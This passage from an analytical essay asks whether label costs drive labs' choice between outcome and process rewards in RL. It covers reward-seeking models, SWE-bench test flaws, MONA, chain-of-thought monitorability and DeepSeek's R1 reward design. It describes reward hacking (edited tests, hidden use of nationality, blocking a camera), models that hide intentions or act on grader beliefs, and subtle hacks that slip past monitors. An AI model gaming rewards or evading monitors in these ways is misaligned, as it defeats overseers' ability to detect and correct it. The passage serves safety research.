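| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model looks more honest than the early version if it predicts that the grader rewards honesty. A lab that tested only that case could conclude that training had improved the model.

Reading the chain of thought would have revealed some of this behavior. In evaluations designed to bring it out, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted this way without explicitly reasoning about the grader.

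The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026) did not find it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, which tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. We can't tell from one failed replication whether the difference comes from the amount of training, the tasks or the model. The o3 results also come from versions that had not had the safety training a lab would normally add before release.

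Reward-seeking may, in theory, become more common as labs buy more environments. Suppose a lab trains a model in 100 environments, each with its own loophole. A trick that exploits one loophole earns rewards in 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can earn them in all of it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalizes this kind of reasoning mathematically. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

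Step scoring might not solve the problem, because a reward-seeking model would also try to please whatever scores its steps. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behavior may change only what the model believes about the grader. Step scores would still help if the grader recognized harmful steps, but the lab would need a different check, such as the test with invented documents, to find out why the model avoids those steps. That audit requires extra training and about 300 attempts per condition, but hardly any human labels.

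### Why even automatic tests need human checks

Outcome checks also cost more than they seem to if the lab has to make sure they are right. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems taken from open-source projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. If each review took half an hour at $120 an hour, the work cost about $306,000, or about $610 for each problem in the final set.

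Many of the tests were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified the faults they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of all the problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

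Just over a third of the audited problems had tests that required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name not given in the problem description, so a correct repair failed unless it used that name. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't specify.

These faults mostly made the tests reject good work, so they are weak evidence that outcome scores reward harmful methods. But a lab that trained on such tests would reward models for guessing what the tests contain.

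OpenAI also found that the training data of every leading model it tested included some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, it recalled release notes for the software in its chain of thought and predicted that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". Its solution passed the tests, and only the chain of thought showed that it had relied on remembered release notes.

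### The case against scoring the reasoning

A chain of thought is useful to a monitor as long as training gives the model no reason to disguise it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing models for bad intentions in their reasoning mostly taught them to hide those intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the ability to monitor reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI had already hidden the reasoning from the judge model in its work on deliberative alignment.

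Leaving a model's private reasoning unscored may be both cheaper and safer, because the lab saves the cost of step labels and is more likely to keep an honest record for its monitors. This is consistent with Ought's case for supervising process, since a lab can still supervise an agent's actions and the work it hands over.

The same problem can affect actions. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that penalties based on a monitor's verdicts can reinforce hacks that the monitor misses. A monitor that works well early in training may therefore miss most of the hacking later.

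Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the test-editing agent's obvious edits and 10% of its subtle ones, and the lab gives a reward of zero to every rollout the monitor catches. The average reward is then 0.1 for an obvious edit, 0.9 for a subtle one, and still 0.4 for an honest attempt. The penalty therefore removes the obvious edits but leaves subtle ones as the most rewarding strategy.

Hu and colleagues propose a way to use the monitor's results without penalizing the model. When the monitor detects a hack, their method confines what the model learns from that rollout to a separate set of parameters, which the lab deletes after training. In their experiments, this could prevent hacks, including ones the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They have tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

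Leaving the reasoning unscored may not be enough to keep it readable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring for safety. By November the company was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes make models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make them better at controlling what they write. Neither ability is a perfect measure of monitorability, but together the results suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor.

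Recent reports also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says pre-release tests show that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

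Some training on the chain of thought might help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's output. Informativeness is measured by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time and "no" the other half, so its answer carries 1 bit of uncertainty. If someone who reads the reasoning can predict the answer with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided 0.53 bits of information.

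This reward requires no human labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. The objection to scoring reasoning is therefore strongest when the score rewards thoughts for looking good, and weaker when it rewards them for revealing what the model will do.

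### Approving actions before the results are known

A lab can also score actions and leave the private reasoning alone. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, does this by changing which rewards an action gets credit for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for later ones:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the immediate reward and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. Under MONA, the action gets credit only for

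r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens. The model can still learn long plans, but each step has to look sensible to the overseer in advance. It has no incentive from training to set up a trick that pays off several steps later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small experiments. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and a program that did little more than pass them. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

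In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, that model's score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA hardly changed. The MONA-trained model achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

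The third experiment used a simple grid world. The agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. To illustrate with invented step counts, pushing in one block as intended might take 10 steps and earn 0.90 points, while blocking the camera and pushing in two blocks might take 30 steps and earn 1.70. In the experiment, agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent didn't.

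In the two language-model experiments, both methods used the same step scores, so paying for step labels was not enough to prevent reward hacking. Reward hacking depended on whether an early action could earn credit from later rewards.

Approving actions by hand would cost about as much as labeling steps, since each action needs its own approval. A lab could instead train a reward model on human judgments or use an AI judge. The approvals don't have to be very accurate. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approvals in the grid world, they could still get strong performance without reward hacking by letting the agent plan a little further ahead.

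But MONA's protection fails if approval depends on what the action leads to. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision on the rewritten application, the score for that decision served as the approval, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Monte Carlo labels also depend on outcomes, so using them as a cheap source of step scores would remove the protection. To keep it, a lab needs judgments of whether an action is sensible, and those ultimately depend on human standards.

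MONA also limits performance. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat a champion in a match where it played a move that experts at first took for a blunder. MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because nobody would have approved it in advance. The method also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected outputs of its tests.

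In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time because those systems could do only limited harm. They recommended better monitoring first. The incidents in 2026 make it harder to assume that the harm is limited, but they don't show that MONA would have prevented them. The researchers tested MONA on small tasks, and its effect on a leading model's performance is unknown.

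### Monitors in use

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence can include actions, outputs and anything else available, so a monitor doesn't have to rely on the chain of thought. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes of a model's internal activity, then uses a reviewing model, an investigating agent and further automated investigation before people respond. Human attention is the most expensive part of this process, so it is reserved for the fewest cases.

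Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a study, cites two of Anthropic's system cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic found that Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

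Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. People have to read little for each output, but the lab still needs confirmed cases of bad behavior to measure how often the tools miss it. Training a model directly against the tools' results could also create the same problem as penalizing its chain of thought, since it might favor bad behavior that the tools can't detect.

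### Which check matters for which task

The best use of a small label budget depends on whether a bad step would show up in the result and how much harm it could do before anyone noticed.

| Task | What a check of the result can miss | Check that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a short answer | Wrong steps that still lead to the right answer | An answer key, with an occasional audit of the reasoning |
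| Formal proof | A valid proof of the wrong statement | Expert review of the statement before training |
| Software repair | Edited tests, hard-coded outputs and recalled solutions | An audit of the tests, and monitoring of the agent's actions |
| Medical or legal advice | Persuasive mistakes that users can't recognize | Expert checks of the claims and the reasons given for them |
| Loan or hiring decisions | Hidden use of nationality or another forbidden factor | An audit that changes only that factor and compares the decisions |
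| Agents with access to live systems | Unauthorized access, deleted data and deception | Monitoring of every action, with people reviewing the alarms |
| Long projects whose measure of success the agent can influence | Tampering with the measure, or early steps that set up a later trick | Approval of actions before the results are known |
| Tests of honesty and safety | Good behavior that depends on what the model thinks the grader wants | Tests that vary those beliefs, and monitoring of internal activity |

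## What have labs chosen, and was cost the reason?

DeepSeek has published R1's reward design and the reasons for it, so R1 is the best case for testing whether label costs determine how a lab supervises its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed much less.

### How DeepSeek rewarded R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first fine-tuning it on human-written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such reasoning is hard to produce in bulk, and that DeepSeek worried a model trained to copy people would pick up their biases and miss better ways to reason. The model was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

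R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek started with R1-Zero solutions that programs had selected for their correct answers, so it needed people mainly to make the reasoning pleasant to read. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a model used those rewrites as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results.

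A version fine-tuned on these examples followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME. DeepSeek blames the small dataset. After more training, the finished R1 scored 79.8%, so starting from reasoning that people had edited did no lasting harm. We don't know what would have happened with reasoning written entirely by people.

R1's later training used several rewards, and some of them did depend on the reasoning.

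| Goal | Source of the reward | What it scored |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in mathematics, code, science and logic | Answer keys and tests | The final answer or program |
| Helpfulness | A reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3 | The final summary only |
| Safety | A reward model trained on 106,000 responses marked safe or unsafe | The reasoning and the summary |
| Consistent language | A program that measured the share of words in the right language | The reasoning |

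DeepSeek did not apply the helpfulness reward to the reasoning because it wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. The safety reward covered the whole response because harmful content could appear in the reasoning too. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. None of these rewards checked whether each step was correct.

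In an appendix on unsuccessful attempts, DeepSeek explains why it didn't use a process reward model in reinforcement learning. It says that general reasoning is hard to divide into steps, that people can't label enough of them, and that labels from models may not be good enough. It also says that a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes compute and complicates the training pipeline. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding searches, but thought they added too little in reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation. It gives no figures for this comparison, and it cautions that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

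DeepSeek still uses programs to grade tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the usual reward models with rubrics and a grader that reasons before it gives a score. The same model does the tasks and grades them, and DeepSeek trains it to do both better with reinforcement learning.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI got its best reward model for competition mathematics from step labels in 2023, but warned that nobody knew whether the result would hold in other fields. Hunter Lightman, the study's lead author, worked on OpenAI's MathGen team, which played a key role in creating the company's reasoning models, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*. OpenAI released a preview of the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that o1 learned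 to use its chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning. It doesn't specify whether the rewards depended on answers, steps or both, and it gives no label counts. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* (2025) reports that more compute for reinforcement learning continued to improve performance with o3.

OpenAI still used a learned model to choose among o1's finished solutions. On AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. This function could be a successor to the process reward model from 2023, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it scored steps or whole solutions, or where its training labels came from.

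*RL backlog*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, says without giving a source that OpenAI spent about 18 months getting o1's initial data. If that is right, o1 needed a lot of carefully prepared data, which may or may not have included human step labels. We know that OpenAI bought step labels for a research project and later trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it did not describe the labels it used for o1, so we can't say that it abandoned step labels.

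OpenAI said it could not train o1's chain of thought to comply with its policies or satisfy user preferences, because it wanted the reasoning to remain useful for monitoring. But it did train models on examples of reasoning about its safety rules, as in its work on deliberative alignment. So the restriction seems to apply to rewarding the reasoning, not to training on examples of it.

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that process-oriented learning, which supervises a model's process, "may be the most promising path" to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability. It compared the method to a coach correcting a learner's technique during practice, when the results may not matter much. Anthropic argued that rewarding a model only for methods that people could understand and that had been justified to them should not encourage deception or the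 pursuit of power and resources. It also planned to study the method's limitations and the effects of combining it with outcome training.

In the same document, Anthropic argued for using fewer human labels because people may not know enough to judge a model's work, may be fooled by it, or may be unable to give enough careful feedback. The company wanted to turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of good AI supervision, and gave Constitutional AI as an early example.

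It is hard to tell how much of Claude's training now rewards methods rather than results. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, including better reinforcement-learning algorithms, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. In 2025 it reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments, which suggests that automatic grading has become important but doesn't show whether the graders check methods or results.

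### Published choices compared

The entries marked "research" may differ from how those labs train their main models.

| Lab and date | Scheme | Human labels | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 (research) | Step labels used to train a process reward model | About 800,000 step labels | More correct answers, and reasoning that people endorse |
| OpenAI, 2024 (o1) | Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, with the source of the reward undisclosed | Undisclosed | Preferences kept out of the reasoning so that it can be monitored |
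| Anthropic, 2022–2026 | AI comparisons based on written principles, now set out in a constitution | About 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness in 2022; hours spent on the 2026 constitution undisclosed | People may be unable to give enough accurate feedback |
| Google DeepMind, 2022 (research) | Answer checks compared with step labels | 9,856 step labels | Answer checks suit tasks with a reliable measure of success, and step labels suit the rest |
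| DeepSeek, 2025 (R1) | Answer keys and tests for reasoning, reward models for helpfulness and safety | People edited and checked thousands of reasoning examples | Human reasoning is hard to scale, and learned rewards lead to reward hacking and retraining costs |
| DeepSeek, 2025 (DeepSeekMath-V2) | A verifier that reads and scores whole proofs | Expert scores for a sample of proofs, number undisclosed | Proofs have no final answer to check |
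| DeepSeek, 2026 (V4) | Rules and tests for easily checked tasks, rubrics and a model grader for the rest | A "minimal set" | The usual reward models need extensive human labeling |
| Alibaba's Qwen, 2025 (research) | A process reward model trained on machine-made step labels | Expert labels for testing | Monte Carlo labels alone missed too many mistakes |
| Moonshot, 2025 (Kimi K2) | The model compares its own responses using rubrics, some written by people | Hours undisclosed | Allows training on tasks that programs can't check |

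### The reasons labs give

The cost of labels is only one of DeepSeek's objections to process reward models. The table shows what would happen to each objection if DeepSeek had enough good labels to train such a model, and if it could instead get an accurate judgment of every step of every rollout.

| Objection | Enough labels to train a reward model | A verdict on every step of every rollout |
|---|---|---|
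| General reasoning is hard to divide into steps | Remains | Remains |
| People can't label enough steps, and models may label them badly | Solved | Solved |
| The main model exploits the reward model | Remains, perhaps in a milder form | Solved |
| Retraining the reward model takes compute and adds complexity | Remains | Solved |
| The benefit is too small for the extra computation | Remains | The computation disappears, but the benefit is still uncertain |

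A bigger label budget would therefore solve only one of the five problems, but unlimited accurate labels would solve most of them. Labs need a learned reward model only because people can't judge millions of outputs, so reward hacking is partly a consequence of expensive labels, even when a lab doesn't mention cost. Unlimited labels would still have to be made carefully, because models can also learn to exploit human mistakes, as Wen and colleagues found with hurried annotators.

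DeepSeek gives human labor more prominence in its account of V4. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that the usual reward models need extensive human labeling, and reports better performance from a grader that needs only a small, varied set of labels. But it also says the grader's reasoning makes scores more robust, so DeepSeek might have switched even if labels had been cheap.

Anthropic argued for AI supervision because people are limited in how well they can judge as well as in how much feedback they can give. These problems get worse together. Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation becomes more expensive as reasoning gets longer, and that people may need a model's help to find errors in tasks near the limits of their expertise.

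Labs choose which reasons to publish, so we should treat their stated reasons with care. OpenAI, for example, lists competitive advantage among the factors in its decision to hide o1's reasoning from users. But DeepSeek presents its low need for human labeling as an achievement, so it has little reason to hide the savings on labels. If cost had been its main objection to process reward models, it could easily have said so.

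### Did cheap step labels bring process supervision back?

DeepSeek's choices suggest that human labor was not the only obstacle to rewarding steps. Math-Shepherd made step labels cheap at the end of 2023, and DeepSeek knew how to make them. Peiyi Wang, the lead author of Math-Shepherd, is one of two people whom *DeepSeek-R1* credits with showing that outcome rewards could produce long chains of thought. The 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm, had also explored process-based rewards. DeepSeek could also have downloaded PRM800K's step labels for free. The company still chose to check only the correctness of answers in R1's reasoning tasks.

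This is good evidence against the simplest version of the cost explanation, but these labels had serious flaws. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's data missed nearly all the mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. PRM800K's labels were better, but they covered another model's much shorter solutions. So we can't infer from DeepSeek's choice what it would have done with step labels that were cheap, accurate and suited to its own model.

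Machine-made labels improved quickly after R1. By the end of 2025, researchers could use a model to label more than half a million solutions for roughly $1,000. In 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* still describes rule-based checks and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to verify. Although step labels had become cheaper, DeepSeek did not announce a return to step rewards for ordinary mathematics and coding.

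More detailed feedback returned in other forms. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier reads the whole proof, because the reasoning in a proof is the result being checked. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models and combining their skills through on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. The student gets feedback throughout its reasoning without anyone having to label the steps. But this feedback rewards similarity to the teacher, so the student could also learn any bad habits the teacher acquired from outcome rewards.

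### Do rich and poor labs choose differently?

By the earlier estimate, a set of step labels as large as PRM800K would cost about $375,000. *DeepSeek-R1* reports spending less than that, $294,000, on the compute to train R1-Zero and R1 and create the fine-tuning data. But the labels would cost only about one fifty-thousandth of what OpenAI is projected to spend on research compute in 2026. If labs avoided step labels because they couldn't afford them, we would expect the richest labs to keep using them.

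Labs' publications show no clear sign that cost was the reason for their choices. Microsoft AI (2026), part of one of the world's richest companies, trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model to reason without examples of reasoning traces. The model learned from task-specific feedback and signals about human preferences and safety. This is close to what DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. DeepSeek is also probably richer than its published costs suggest, since they leave out most of the experiments that led to the final runs.

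Microsoft made its choice more than a year after DeepSeek published R1's method, so it is weak evidence that the approach would appeal to a rich lab regardless of what others had done. The most important comparison is also missing, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it rewards its reasoning models.

Even if all the rich labs had made the same choice as DeepSeek, cost could still be the reason. A lab that can afford step labels may prefer answer checks because they work about as well for less money. A rich lab would also struggle to recruit and manage the thousands of people needed to label every step of a run like R1-Zero's. The similarity between rich and poor labs is therefore better evidence against the idea that labs couldn't pay for step labels than against the idea that they wanted to save money.

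Labs with little compute can also copy a stronger model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when trained instead on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared, mostly with its own models. Creating these examples took only about $10,000 of compute. A small lab with access to such examples has little reason to buy step labels, or even to run much reinforcement learning itself.

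### What does DeepSeek do without an answer key?

Comparing tasks within DeepSeek is more informative than comparing labs, because the researchers, infrastructure and preferences stay largely the same, but only some tasks have an answer key.

DeepSeek first responded by choosing tasks that programs could grade. *DeepSeek-R1* left out proofs and used 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. With four options, a random guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time, however bad the reasoning. DeepSeek also collected 7,655 competition programming problems whose official tests were not public, and had a model write new tests. It discarded tests that rejected programs known to be correct, then selected those that exposed errors in programs known to be faulty. This takes some work, but DeepSeek could reuse programs that people had already written and submitted.

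For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek used people to help create training examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred updates. It later paid experts to score proofs, and its V4 model uses rubrics. So DeepSeek relies more on human judgment when it has no answer key. The people judged whole responses or proofs, or wrote criteria. DeepSeek does not report having them label individual steps for training.

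An answer key is both cheaper than human judgment and harder for a model to exploit, so this comparison can't separate cost from reward hacking. R1's helpfulness reward separates them better, because DeepSeek had to use a learned reward model there and only had to choose whether people or a model would compare the responses. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. At the $0.67 that Lee and colleagues estimated for a human comparison of two summaries, human labels for these pairs would have cost about $44,000, or just over half of the $82,000 in compute for training R1 itself. That would be a noticeable saving, but a lab could easily afford the human labels, so the speed and convenience of using a model may have mattered as much as the price.

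OpenAI also has to train models on work that programs can't easily check. Lightman told TechCrunch that agents' limits on subjective tasks were "a data problem". His colleague Noam Brown said the company had new, general-purpose reinforcement-learning techniques for skills that are hard to verify. OpenAI used them to build its first model to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where solutions are proofs. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the team, presents the techniques as useful far beyond competition mathematics. If they are, OpenAI has made progress on tasks without answer keys, but TechCrunch doesn't report how much human judgment this took.

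### Explanations other than cost

Labs may check final answers simply because this now works well enough, as it did for R1-Zero. The results depended on the strength of the starting model, though. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved larger models, but models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Stronger starting models could explain why outcome rewards became more attractive in 2024 and 2025, just as step labels were getting cheaper.

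Reward hacking is a strong explanation for why labs avoid learned step rewards in long training runs. Gadetsky and colleagues saw it happen quickly even with a process reward model built from existing human labels, so cheaper labels would not have prevented it. However, DeepSeek used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety near the end of R1's training. Its 2026 model grader also shows that the risk doesn't stop a lab from using learned rewards when it has no simple check.

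The best evidence that labs chose methods for engineering simplicity comes from methods that DeepSeek rejected even though they need no human labels. One was a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial response and is used in training to judge whether an attempt is going better than expected. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a value model is usually about as large as the main model, and that the final reward is hard to predict when the main model may later revise what it has written. GRPO doesn't need a value model. DeepSeek also gave up on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a solution, because there were too many to search and it was hard to train a model to guide the search.

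The time and compute needed for automatic checks can limit a lab even when it pays nothing for labels. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took a long time to evaluate, and R1 improved little on those tasks as a result.

Wanting readable reasoning can lead a lab either to reward the reasoning or to avoid rewarding it. DeepSeek rewarded reasoning for staying in one language, which made it easier for users to follow. OpenAI avoided rewarding o1's reasoning for pleasing users or complying with policy, which it hoped would keep the reasoning honest enough to monitor. Neither decision directly explains why a lab would avoid rewarding correct steps, but rewarding the reasoning could make it less useful to the monitors that labs now rely on. That risk is a reason for labs to avoid step rewards today. It explains less well why DeepSeek avoided them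 in 2025, because DeepSeek's safety reward already scored the reasoning.
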